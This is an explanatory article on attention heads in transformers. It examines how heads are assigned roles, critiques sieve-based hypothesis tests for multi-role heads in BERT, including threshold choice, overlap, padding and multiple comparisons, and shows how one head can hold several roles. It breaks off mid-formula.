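# Several roles in one attention head, and the multiple-comparisons problem in testing for them

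## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to give it a role?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A model contains hundreds or thousands of heads, and each moves information from some positions in a text to others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, give heads roles such as "attends to the previous token" or "copies a repeated name". They usually look for roles by scoring every head against every role on a list, so one head can collect several labels. A head with two or more distinct roles is called a multi-role head or, in much of the literature, a "polysemantic head". The scoring also involves a very large number of tests, so some heads pass by chance. This is the multiple-comparisons problem, and it makes a head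 with two labels hard to interpret, because the extra label may reflect a real role or just chance.

### How a head works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a component called the MLP processes each token's vector on its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position, as it is updated through the layers, the residual stream. Every layer computes a result from the residual stream and adds it back.

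GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads. The heads in a layer work in parallel and the layer adds their outputs together, so it makes sense to speak of one head's contribution.

Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A head has four matrices of learned numbers, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and it works as follows:

1. It computes a query for the current position, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key for every position it may attend to, $k_j = W_K x_j$. In GPT-style models those are the current position and the earlier ones.
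2. It scores each pair by how well query and key match: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$. The weights are positive and sum to 1.
4. It computes a value for each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and averages the values using the weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
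5. It multiplies the average by the output matrix, $h_i = W_O r_i$, and adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat", and the scores from "sat" to the three tokens are 0, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 20.1 and 2.7, so the weights are about 0.042, 0.844 and 0.114. Most of the head's output at "sat" then comes from "cat".

Since the weights must sum to 1, a head always attends somewhere, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often use certain tokens as a resting position when this happens. The value vectors at those tokens are small, so the head moves almost no information even though it attends to them strongly. The resting position is commonly the first token. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found that the first token was the dominant target of 54% to 78% of heads in three models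 with about one billion active parameters each.

The matrices enter the calculation only in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which sets the attention weights and so where the head attends. $W_O$ and $W_V$ form the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes when it attends there. Knowing where a head attends is therefore not enough to know what it writes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. Of the two circuits, only the OV circuit is still in use in the second run, and in a model built only from attention layers, the output is then a linear function of the input tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also notes that the two circuits have different parameters, which researchers can study in isolation.

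### Three definitions of a role

A head's role is the job researchers say it does. They define it by where the head attends, what it writes, or what the model does worse without it.

Attention is the easiest of these to measure. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu scores every head on six patterns: attention to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token, to the token just after such a copy, to the first token, to the current token itself, and to the tokens two to five places back. The score, selectivity, is a head's attention to the pattern's target divided by a baseline for other positions. The sieve bias score is similar but divides by the average attention to all tokens in the input. Xu labels a head with a pattern when its selectivity reaches 30. To choose heads to remove from the model, Xu raises the cut-off to 50 for the after-the-copy pattern and 100 for the previous-token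 pattern.

Xu's formula for selectivity gives the baseline as $1/(T-k)$ for a text of $T$ tokens with $k$ targets. With 256 tokens and one target, no score could exceed 255, yet Xu reports previous-token scores in the millions. Such scores make sense only if the denominator is the head's measured attention to other positions, which is close to zero when the head attends almost nowhere else. A very high selectivity therefore shows that a head puts almost no attention on other positions, but it does not measure how much the head matters.

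To define a head's role by its output, researchers examine its OV circuit. Multiplying the circuit by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices gives a matrix that shows how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. A copying head raises the score of the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues classified 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads, using the signs of this matrix's eigenvalues as a summary. They warned that a matrix can pass this check and still lower some tokens' own scores.

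The definition by effect relies on ablation, which means removing a head's output, or replacing it with an average, and measuring what the model then does worse. Ablation is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. $W_O$ has already mixed the layer's heads by that point, so the code removed part of every head's contribution. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, its results had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the five heads that each method ranked most important did not overlap. Even a correct zeroing puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, which can itself worsen performance.

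### When the definitions disagree

The previous-token head has one of the simplest roles. It is best known for providing information that induction heads use. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and predicts that token again. It can find the right position because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has written, at each position, which token came just before. Elhage and colleagues found a previous-token head in the first layer of a two-layer model. It attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two places back.

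The search for heads with a given role can also start from their effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with names, looked for heads that directly influence the keys of induction heads. It then checked where those heads attend and found that they attend primarily to the previous token, so the definitions by effect and by attention agree in this case.

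They also agree in Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads. When Xu ablated the eight heads with the highest previous-token selectivity, accuracy on an induction test fell from 4.05% to zero. Ablating random heads from the same layers left it at 4.40%. The fall to zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 4.05% baseline is only 81 correct answers out of 2,000. Also, when Xu repeated the random control for a larger set of heads in that model, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3% depending on which heads were chosen.

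The agreement ends when the task changes. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated heads chosen by the same rule in three models and tested the models on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Accuracy dropped by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B, from 90.4%. It rose by 6 points in OLMo 1B and by 26 points in OLMoE, a model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Part of OLMoE's gain may come from ranking non-name words first less often, since it did so on about 41% of the prompts before any ablation. Still, heads with the same attention pattern were necessary for the task only in Pythia 1B.

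The same experiments found heads whose attention pattern fit a role but whose removal didn't have the expected effect. In Pythia 1B, five heads attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name, as a head that copies the name forward should. Removing them raised accuracy by 7 points, while removing random heads raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Xu concluded that earlier layers had already computed the answer. Heads can also have the effect without the pattern. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes heads in OLMoE that lost the induction attention pattern during training but remained necessary for induction.

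Similarly, a head's output may not match what its attention pattern suggests. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave the model Gemma-2 9B sums with every answer one too high, such as "1+1=3", and traced how it learned to add the extra one. Some of the heads involved attend from each wrong answer to the "=" just before it, so Ye and colleagues named them previous-token heads. They hypothesize that these heads record that the answer differs from the one the model predicted. This would be a different function from recording which token came before, and the attention pattern would not reveal it.

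In *HeadVis*, a tool from the AI company Anthropic for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches words by sound. It attends from "gleam" to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in a poem. This attention is unusual, but the head's OV circuit then copies the line break exactly as a standard induction head would. A score that counts only exact repetitions misses this behaviour. The researchers add that a head's behaviour on a broad sample of text rarely matches what one would infer from a narrow task, so its label also depends on which texts were used to assign it.

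"This is a previous-token head" can be a claim about a head's attention weights, the information it passes on, or what it does on one task in one model. Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others.

### Early labels by threshold

Labelling heads by cut-off goes back to studies of translation models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) examined the 48 heads in the part of a transformer that reads the source sentence, where heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. They called a head positional if, at least 90% of the time, its maximum attention weight fell on one relative position, in practice the word just before or just after.

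Voita and colleagues used a different rule for syntactic heads. They counted how often a head's maximum attention weight linked two words in a given grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Many relations usually hold between neighbouring words, so a head that always attends one place to the left would score well without tracking grammar. They therefore compared each head with a baseline that always picks the relation's most common relative position, and called the head syntactic if it was at least 10% more accurate. In one English–Russian model, the best head for the link from verb to object reached 78% accuracy against a baseline of 41%. The best head for the link from noun to adjective reached 74% against 72%, which did not meet the threshold.

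When the team then pruned heads from the model step by step, heads with these roles were among the last removed. In that model, at least, the heads whose attention patterns fit a role were largely the important ones. Some heads met the criteria for several roles, particularly once few heads remained.

The 90% and 10% cut-offs were sensible conventions, but neither came with an estimate of how often a head without the role would pass. The syntactic rule alone required 384 comparisons, covering four relations in two directions for each of the 48 heads.

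### Testing one head for one role

A statistical test supplies that missing estimate. It starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what "no role" would mean. For the previous-token role, the null hypothesis could be that a head attends to the previous token no more than to a random position. A researcher measures the head's average attention to the previous token, then repeats the measurement for, say, 500 randomly chosen targets. Xu used random targets this way to set a noise floor for induction scores.

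The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the head lacks the role. If 4 of the 500 random targets receive at least as much attention as the previous token, the usual estimate of the p-value is $(4+1)/(500+1)$, or about 0.01. A researcher who declares a role whenever p is at most 0.05 will wrongly declare one, a false positive, in about 5% of tests on heads without the role.

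Huang gives a real example that uses a group of heads instead of one. Huang used half of a set of word-copying prompts to pick the five heads in GPT-2 small whose individual removal hurt performance most, then measured their effect on the other half so that the selection would not inflate the result. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. None of 1,000 random groups of five heads had as large an average effect, giving p = 1/1001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws.

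That result rejects the null hypothesis that any five heads would have the same effect. A small p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis being tested, so it doesn't show that these five are copying heads. They might be important for everything. Huang tested this separately by checking whether removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic, relative to removing random heads. The p-value was 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun, so neither result supported the narrower claim that these heads are specific to copying.

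A large p-value can also mean that the test had too little power, where power is the probability of detecting a role that exists. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, and a test based on accuracy would have had no power. Huang used log-probability instead, which can still fall when every answer is wrong.

### The table of heads and roles

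In practice researchers rarely stop at one head and one role. They fill a table with a row for each head, a column for each role and a test in each cell. With Xu's six attention patterns, the table for GPT-2 small has 864 cells:

| Head | Previous token | After earlier copy (induction) | Earlier copy | First token | Current token | Two to five back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 0 | $p_{1,1}$ | $p_{1,2}$ | $p_{1,3}$ | $p_{1,4}$ | $p_{1,5}$ | $p_{1,6}$ |
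| Layer 0, head 1 | $p_{2,1}$ | $p_{2,2}$ | $p_{2,3}$ | $p_{2,4}$ | $p_{2,5}$ | $p_{2,6}$ |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Layer 11, head 11 | $p_{144,1}$ | $p_{144,2}$ | $p_{144,3}$ | $p_{144,4}$ | $p_{144,5}$ | $p_{144,6}$ |

Tables of this kind have become very large. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that the website Neuronpedia now covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, and that users can search the heads by precomputed scores. A table with a row for each of these heads and six columns would have more than 216,000 cells.

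Each column of the table lists the candidates for one role, and a row with two or more small p-values marks a possible multi-role head. How strong that evidence is depends on the family of tests, which is the set of tests over which a researcher wants to limit errors. For GPT-2 small, the family might be the six tests on one head, the 144 tests for one role, or all 864 tests. A larger family is more likely to contain at least one false positive.

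## How did testing each role separately come to give one head several roles?

Many early studies of attention heads gave each head a single label. In one, researchers treated each head's attention weights as an image and trained a classifier to sort the images by type. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, instead ran a separate statistical test for each role on each head. A head could therefore pass several tests and receive several labels, and many did.

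Pande and colleagues wrote that no earlier work had used formal hypothesis tests to classify heads. They studied the 144 heads (12 layers of 12) in one version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. These heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The team concluded that many of them have several roles. But a head can pass these tests with a small share of its attention, and some roles share most of their targets, so a second label is weaker evidence of a second role than it seems.

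### The sieve and its score

For each role, Pande and colleagues first list the tokens that a head with that role should attend to from a given token. They call this set the attention sieve. They used four roles:

- The local sieve holds the current token and its neighbours up to two places away, usually five tokens in all.
- The syntactic sieve holds the tokens that are grammatically related to the current one, according to an automatic parser.
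- The delimiter sieve holds the markers that BERT's input format adds to a text: one at the start, and a separator after each sentence.
- The block sieve holds the tokens in the same sentence as the current one. It only makes sense for inputs of two sentences.

They then compute the head's sieve bias score for that role:

$$\beta_h^f(t,I) = \left(\frac{\sum_{s \in S} \alpha_h(t,s)}{|S|}\right) \Big/ \left(\frac{\sum_{t' \in I} \alpha_h(t,t')}{|I|}\right)$$

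Here $\alpha_h(t,s)$ is the attention weight of head $h$ from token $t$ to token $s$, $S$ is the sieve for role $f$ at token $t$, and $|S|$ and $|I|$ are the numbers of tokens in the sieve and in the input. A head that attends equally to every token scores 1 on every role. A score of 3 means the average token in the sieve receives three times as much attention as the average token in the input.

The ratio dates from 2020, when Pande, Budhraja and colleagues used it in *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models* to compare attention to nearby tokens with attention to grammatically related ones. They averaged the score over all tokens in a sentence and then over sentences. In 2021 they did not specify how they combined token scores into one score per input, which matters for the block role.

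### The test

Pande and colleagues trained their own copy of BERT and fine-tuned it separately on four tasks. In MRPC and QQP, the model judges whether two texts are paraphrases. In QNLI, it judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2, whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. For each task they ran 1,000 test inputs through the model, which gave 1,000 scores for each head and role.

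The null hypothesis is that a head's mean score over all possible inputs is at most 3. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar\beta - 3}{s/\sqrt{1000}}$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the mean of the 1,000 scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. The test is one-tailed, so only a mean above 3 counts as evidence for the role. When the p-value was below 0.05, the team gave the head the role. Four roles, 144 heads and four tasks make 2,304 tests, and they reported no correction for that number.

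Pande and colleagues argued that a test was necessary because a few unusual inputs can inflate an average. They showed a head that failed the test even though its average score was high enough to assign it a role under a cut-off of 3. With 1,000 inputs, though, the test is almost the same as the cut-off. The p-value falls below 0.05 when $z$ exceeds 1.645, which requires a mean above $3 + 0.052s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If $s$ is 2, a head passes with a mean of about 3.10.

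The test also gives little protection against outliers, because it still tests the mean. Suppose a head scores 2 on 950 inputs and 30 on the other 50. A score of 30 is possible when the sieve is one token in an input of 40. The head's mean is 3.4, its standard deviation is about 6.1, and $z$ is about 2.07, so it receives the role with a p-value of about 0.02, even though it scored below the threshold on 95% of the inputs.

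### Eight roles in one head

On average across the four tasks, about 106 of the 144 heads (73.43%) passed as delimiter heads, and only 13 to 14 (9.37%) had no role. Between 42.1% and 88.8% of syntactic heads were also local heads, depending on the task, with a mean of 70.9%. Block heads overlapped only slightly with local and syntactic heads.

Pande and colleagues then divided the roles more finely, into nine. They separated the start marker from the separators, split local attention into previous and next tokens, and split the syntactic role into four grammatical relations: subject, direct object, adjective modifier and adverb modifier. They left the block role whole. On QNLI, one head in layer 7 passed eight of the nine tests, while another head in the same layer passed only the separator test.

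Pande (2021) wrote in *The Heads Hypothesis*, a blog post about the paper, that roles are not mutually exclusive: "A single attention head can perform multiple functional roles".

The labels varied with the task. On three tasks, heads with several roles were most common in layers 5 to 9, but on QQP they were more common in the early layers. Each task had its own fine-tuned model and its own texts, so either could have caused the difference. The texts seem more likely, because Pande and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed average scores little in the first eight layers, although an average can hide changes in individual heads. In the last four layers, fine-tuning lowered attention to the separators and raised the block score.

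### How much attention a role requires

The attention weights from a token sum to 1, so the average attention to all tokens is always $1/|I|$. If $m$ is the total attention on the sieve, which is called its attention mass, the score simplifies to

$$\beta = \frac{|I|}{|S|} \times m$$

To score above 3, a head needs an attention mass of more than $3|S|/|I|$. The requirement is low when the sieve is small or the input is long:

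| Tokens in the sieve | Mass needed, 20-token input | Mass needed, 40-token input | Mass needed, 128-token input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.117 |
| Half the input | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

In a 40-token input with two delimiters, a head can qualify as a delimiter head even if 85% of its attention goes to other tokens. Pande and colleagues described the threshold as three times the attention on tokens outside the sieve, but their formula compares the sieve with the whole input. At the threshold score of 3, a token in a two-token sieve gets on average about 3.4 times as much attention as a token outside it in this 40-token input. For a five-token sieve, the ratio is 4.2.

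A head can meet these requirements for several roles at once. Suppose that, from one token in a 40-token input, a head gives 16% of its attention to the two delimiters, 38% to the five local tokens and 8% to a subject token further away. Its scores for the three roles are 3.2, 3.04 and 3.2. If it scores about the same on other inputs, it passes all three tests, even though the sieves share no tokens and 38% of its attention goes to the remaining 32 tokens. A head can score above 3 on every sieve in a non-overlapping set if the sieves together cover less than a third of the input, which is up to 13 tokens out of 40.

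So a head with diffuse attention can receive more labels than one with a sharp focus. A head that always puts 95% of its attention on the start marker passes one fine-grained test, while the diffuse head in the example passes three. The score cannot show whether the diffuse head has several roles or one vague one.

A head can also have several roles without dividing its attention between them, because its attention weights have to sum to 1 only for each token it attends from. For example, it could attend from verbs to their subjects and from nouns to their adjectives, with nearly all its attention on the target each time. Such a head is a much better candidate for having several roles than one that spreads its attention diffusely, but both get more than one label when each role is tested separately.

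Because the score depends on input length, a head can also get the label on long inputs but not on short ones, even if it behaves the same way on both. A head that always gives 15% of its attention to two delimiters scores 1.5 on a 20-token input and 9.6 on a 128-token input. This might account for some of the differences between tasks.

Delimiter labels are especially hard to interpret. Heads often attend to particular tokens by default, and Pande and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that BERT's heads attend to separators when their usual function doesn't apply. *Effective attention* is what remains of the attention weights after removing the part that cancels out when the head averages its value vectors, and so cannot affect its output. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) applied this measure to attention from the start marker in BERT's last layer. With ordinary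 weights, separators were among the two most attended types of token on every task except QNLI. With effective attention, they were among the top two only on SST-2, and the weight appeared to shift to nouns, verbs and pronouns. Attention to the start marker itself barely changed. So, at least in that layer, a head can be given a separator label because of attention that has little effect on its output.

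### When the same attention counts twice

The local and syntactic sieves overlap because grammatically related words are often close together. In "dogs bark", the subject of "bark" is also the previous word. Suppose the phrase is part of a 40-token input and a head attends from "bark" to "dogs" with a weight of 0.4. The local score is $(40/5) \times 0.4 = 3.2$ and the subject score is $(40/1) \times 0.4 = 16$, so the head passes both thresholds with the same attention to one word.

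This can happen even if a head has no sensitivity to grammar. For example, a head might give 62.5% of its attention to the five local tokens, divided equally, and the rest equally to the other 35. Its local score is then 5. A grammatically related token scores 5 if it lies within two places and about 0.43 if it lies further away. If more than about 56% of related tokens are within two places, the head's average syntactic score exceeds 3, and it is classed as syntactic even though it doesn't distinguish a subject from any other neighbouring word.

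Voita and colleagues had guarded against this in 2019 by requiring syntactic heads to beat a positional baseline by 10%. Pande and colleagues criticised that margin as subjective, and their own method replaced the positional baseline with even attention to all tokens. This made scores comparable across roles, but it removed the control that distinguished heads that follow grammar from heads that follow distance.

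They recognised the overlap, writing that a head attending to nearby tokens "invariably also attends to syntactically related tokens". They supported this with rank correlations between local and syntactic scores of 0.78 for QNLI, 0.81 for QQP, 0.85 for MRPC and 0.73 for SST-2. Such high correlations are unsurprising when two scores count many of the same attention weights. The correlations are evidence that the tests measure similar things, which weakens the case that a head with both labels has two roles.

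More detailed results fit the same explanation. Heads with the subject role often also had the next-token role, and heads with the direct-object role often had the previous-token role. In English, a verb usually follows its subject and precedes its object, so a head that attends one token forward will often attend from a subject to its verb, and one that attends one token back will often attend from an object to its verb.

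Pande and colleagues made a better comparison in their 2020 paper. They removed every token within two places from the syntactic set before computing the score, so the same attention could not count as both local and syntactic. They used the same four tasks plus two translation tasks. In four of the six, more than a quarter of heads had a local score above 3. Far fewer heads had a syntactic score above 3, which suggests that much of the syntactic attention in the 2021 results went to neighbouring words.

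They also trained models whose heads could use only nearby tokens. Limiting every head in BERT to two places on either side lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 90.05% on QQP and from 90.8% to 88.3% on QNLI. A translation model with the same kind of restriction on its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, lost 0.14 points on the BLEU scale of translation quality for English to Russian and gained 0.11 for English to German. Local attention is therefore enough for most of the performance on these tasks. That doesn't prove the syntactic heads of an ordinary BERT are merely local, since a model trained under a restriction can learn other ways to do the task.

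Some heads may still track grammar as well as position. To find them, a researcher would have to look at cases where the two roles have different targets, such as a subject that is five words away from its verb.

### Where the threshold came from

Pande and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 partly by judgement and partly from their data. The mean score over all heads, roles, tasks and inputs was about 2.8, which they rounded up. They then ran the tests on the same scores.

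Using the same data to set a threshold and to test against it can bias the results. The direct effect is probably small here, because the mean comes from about 2.3 million scores, so no single head can move it far. A bigger problem is that the mean combines roles with very different ranges. In a 40-token input, the maximum score is 20 for a two-token sieve, 8 for a five-token sieve and 2 for a sieve that holds half the input. A different list of roles would have produced a different mean and perhaps a different threshold. If the mean had been 3.1, the same rule would have set the threshold at 4, and a local head would have needed 50% of its attention on the five nearby tokens instead of 37.5%.

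In 2020 the team had already tried thresholds from 1 to 5 and singled out 3 for a closer look, calling it high. This makes it less likely that they chose 3 to produce particular results in 2021, but it doesn't give 3 any special meaning.

As further support, they pointed out that only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, so nearly every test had a clear result. This is mostly because they used 1,000 inputs. With that many, a p-value lands in that range only if the head's mean score is within $0.052s$ of the threshold. If the standard deviation $s$ is 2, that means a mean between 2.90 and 3.10. A threshold of 2 or 4 would also have produced clear results unless many heads had means very close to it. Clear p-values do suggest that few labels depend on which inputs were sampled, but they are not evidence that 3 is the right threshold.

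### Block heads that should not exist

The formula conflicts with one of the reported results. If a sieve holds half of the input, then $|I|/|S| = 2$, so even a head that puts all its attention on the sieve scores only 2 and cannot pass a threshold of 3. Yet Pande and colleagues reported block heads on all three sentence-pair tasks, and in every layer on MRPC.

Unequal sentence lengths do not resolve this if the score is an average over all tokens. Let the two sentences have $a$ and $b$ tokens, with $a + b = n$. A token in one sentence can score at most $n/a$, and a token in the other at most $n/b$. The highest possible average is

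$$\frac{1}{n}\left(a \cdot \frac{n}{a} + b \cdot \frac{n}{b}\right) = 2$$

whatever the lengths are. Leaving BERT's three markers out of the blocks raises the limit slightly, to $2n/(n-3)$. For 40 tokens this is 2.16, and it exceeds 3 only for inputs of fewer than nine tokens.

Sentence length could affect the scores if they came only from tokens in the shorter sentence. With a 10-token question in a 40-token input, a token in the question could score up to 4. Averaging over all tokens, as the team did in 2020, would rule this out.

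Padding is another possible cause. Software often adds empty positions to short inputs to make all inputs the same length, and models give those positions no attention. Suppose an input has 40 real tokens but the calculation counts 128 positions. Every score is then 3.2 times what it should be, and a block score can reach 6.4. A head that attends equally to all the real tokens would score 3.2 on every role and could pass every test.

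Pande and colleagues don't discuss padding or unequal sentence lengths in the 2021 paper, but they released their code, and the way it counts tokens would show whether padding was included. An error in the choice of tokens to average over might affect only the block role, whereas padding would also have inflated the delimiter, local and syntactic scores, and therefore the number of heads with several roles.

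Pande and colleagues' results don't clearly favour padding as the explanation. If padding had inflated the scores this much, we would expect more overlap between block heads and local heads. A token's neighbours are nearly always in its own sentence, so a strongly local head puts most of its attention inside the block and should often pass both tests. They found only marginal overlap. Without an explanation for how any head passed the block test, the test's results are not reliable evidence about BERT.

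### What later researchers kept

The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) describes the method, including the sieve, the score and the score's threshold. Later studies still score heads against a list of patterns, but some have gone back to giving each head one label.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) assigns each head to the pattern that explains the largest share of a sample of tokens chosen using ablation. That share need not be a majority. In the paper's example, a head with 30% bracket matching, 20% common word sequences, 10% sequences with gaps and 40% unexplained tokens counts as a bracket-matching head. The researchers supplemented this rule with manual inspection. The rule prevents a head from collecting several labels, but it also hides any real second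 role.

Xu also gives each head only one label, for the pattern with the highest selectivity. The threshold of 30 is ten times that of Pande and colleagues, but it isn't necessarily ten times as strict, because the inputs can be much longer. With 256 tokens and one target, a selectivity of 30 requires only about 11% to 12% of the head's attention, depending on how one calculates the baseline. Several patterns could pass together at that level, so the labels are exclusive only because Xu keeps the top one.

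Timkey and Linzen (*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, 2026) kept the labels that an earlier study had assigned based on attention, but also tested what the heads do. They studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects more often than a positional baseline predicts. They tested these heads on 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where another noun, the distractor, stands between the subject and the verb. A head that attends only to nearby words would attend to "bed" instead of "flower", so these sentences distinguish attention based on position from attention based on grammar.

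Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the distractor at the verb. If the model relied on these heads to find the subject, it should have favoured a word that suits "bed", such as "made", over one that suits "flower", such as "blooming". They scored the model's predictions on a scale where 1 matches its predictions when the subject is the only noun and 0 matches its predictions when the distractor is the only noun. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the subject.

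They also compared the four heads with random sets of four others. On the word-pair measure, the random set had the larger effect in 12.32% of simulations, which did not meet their 5% criterion. On a measure that used the model's predictions for every possible next word, this happened in 3.46% of simulations, which did. Since they tried two measures, the probability that at least one would pass by chance was higher than 5%. The model may have information about the subject elsewhere, so these heads could carry it without being necessary. The study covers only one model and one type of sentence. In that case, the heads' syntactic label was a poor guide to how much the model relied on them, even though they had passed a positional baseline that the sieve test lacks.

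## Can a single head do several different jobs?

A single attention head can do several different jobs. Nothing in its design limits it to one role, and in a few cases researchers have interfered with one head and seen the model get worse at two or more unrelated tasks. It is much less certain how common such heads are. The best-known estimate is that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several roles. That estimate comes from reading short lists of features for each head, and the same study confirmed multiple roles by experiment for only one head.

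### How one head can hold two roles

The sieve test could not distinguish a head with several roles from one with diffuse attention. Building a small head by hand shows what a multi-role head would look like.

Written with the QK circuit as a single matrix, $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$, a head's attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, writes this matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

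$$\Omega = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top \qquad\text{so that}\qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_r \sigma_r\, (u_r \cdot x_i)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix made from two vectors, $u_r$ and $v_r$, and a positive number $\sigma_r$, its singular value. The $u$ vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v$ vectors. A piece affects the score only if the current token's vector has a component along $u_r$ and the other token's vector has one along $v_r$. The number of pieces cannot exceed the number of entries in a key vector, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) found that the model's heads have all 64.

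Interpretability researchers usually treat a token's vector as a sum of features, which are directions that represent properties such as "this token is a verb". If $u_r$ and $v_r$ are both feature directions, the piece directs attention from tokens with the first feature to tokens with the second. A method in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, explains real attention scores by splitting each one into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

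Now take four features at right angles to one another, for verbs, nouns, closing brackets and opening brackets, and give the head two rules:

$$\frac{\Omega}{\sqrt{d_k}} = 5\, e_{\text{verb}}\, e_{\text{noun}}^\top + 5\, e_{\text{close}}\, e_{\text{open}}^\top$$

The text is "( dogs bark )", and each of its four tokens has one of the features. From "bark", the score for "dogs" is 5 and the other scores are 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4, the softmax gives "dogs" a weight of $148.4/150.4$, or 0.987. From the closing bracket, almost all the attention goes to the opening one:

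| Attention from | "(" | "dogs" | "bark" | ")" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bark" | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.007 | not visible |
| ")" | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The head has two sharp attention patterns and has used only two of its pieces. It can also write something different in each case. Let its OV circuit be

$$W_O W_V = g_1 e_{\text{noun}}^\top + g_2 e_{\text{open}}^\top$$

where $g_1$ tells later layers "here is the subject" and $g_2$ tells them "a bracket was open". The head then writes $0.987\,g_1 + 0.007\,g_2$ at "bark" and $0.007\,g_1 + 0.980\,g_2$ at the closing bracket. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are at right angles, later layers can read either message without confusing it with the other.

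An attention head can have unrelated roles and keep them separate on its own. Luger and colleagues point out that an MLP neuron cannot do this. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell which one occurred.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) similarly describes real heads as gated channels. Information passes between two tokens when together they activate a matching pair of singular vectors in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit, provided the corresponding singular values are large enough.

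### What limits the number of roles

The two rules do not interfere because no token triggers both. Suppose the tokeniser merges the last two tokens into one, "bark)", which has both features. Its scores for "(" and "dogs" are now both 5, and each gets a weight of about 0.498, so the head writes each message at half strength.

A head doesn't have to divide its attention equally. If the bracket rule had a strength of 7, the opening bracket would get 0.880 of the attention and "dogs" only 0.119. A head could use such differences to attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise. Luger and colleagues raise this possibility, but they studied only one pair of tokens at a time and could not say how often heads do this.

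The OV circuit also constrains a head, because it is one fixed matrix. The head's output depends on which tokens it attends to, not on which rule caused the attention. Suppose our head had a third rule, from pronouns to nouns. If a verb and a pronoun both attended to "dogs" with the same weight, the head would write the same vector at both. That vector could encode that the noun is plural and refers to animals, but later layers would have to extract the relevant part.

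How costly is it to serve two tasks from the same position? Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, worked out one case exactly. A single head reads a list of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$, and a linear classifier must recover the smallest number from the head's output while another recovers the largest. They proved that this requires

$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\ge\; \min\left\{\left\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

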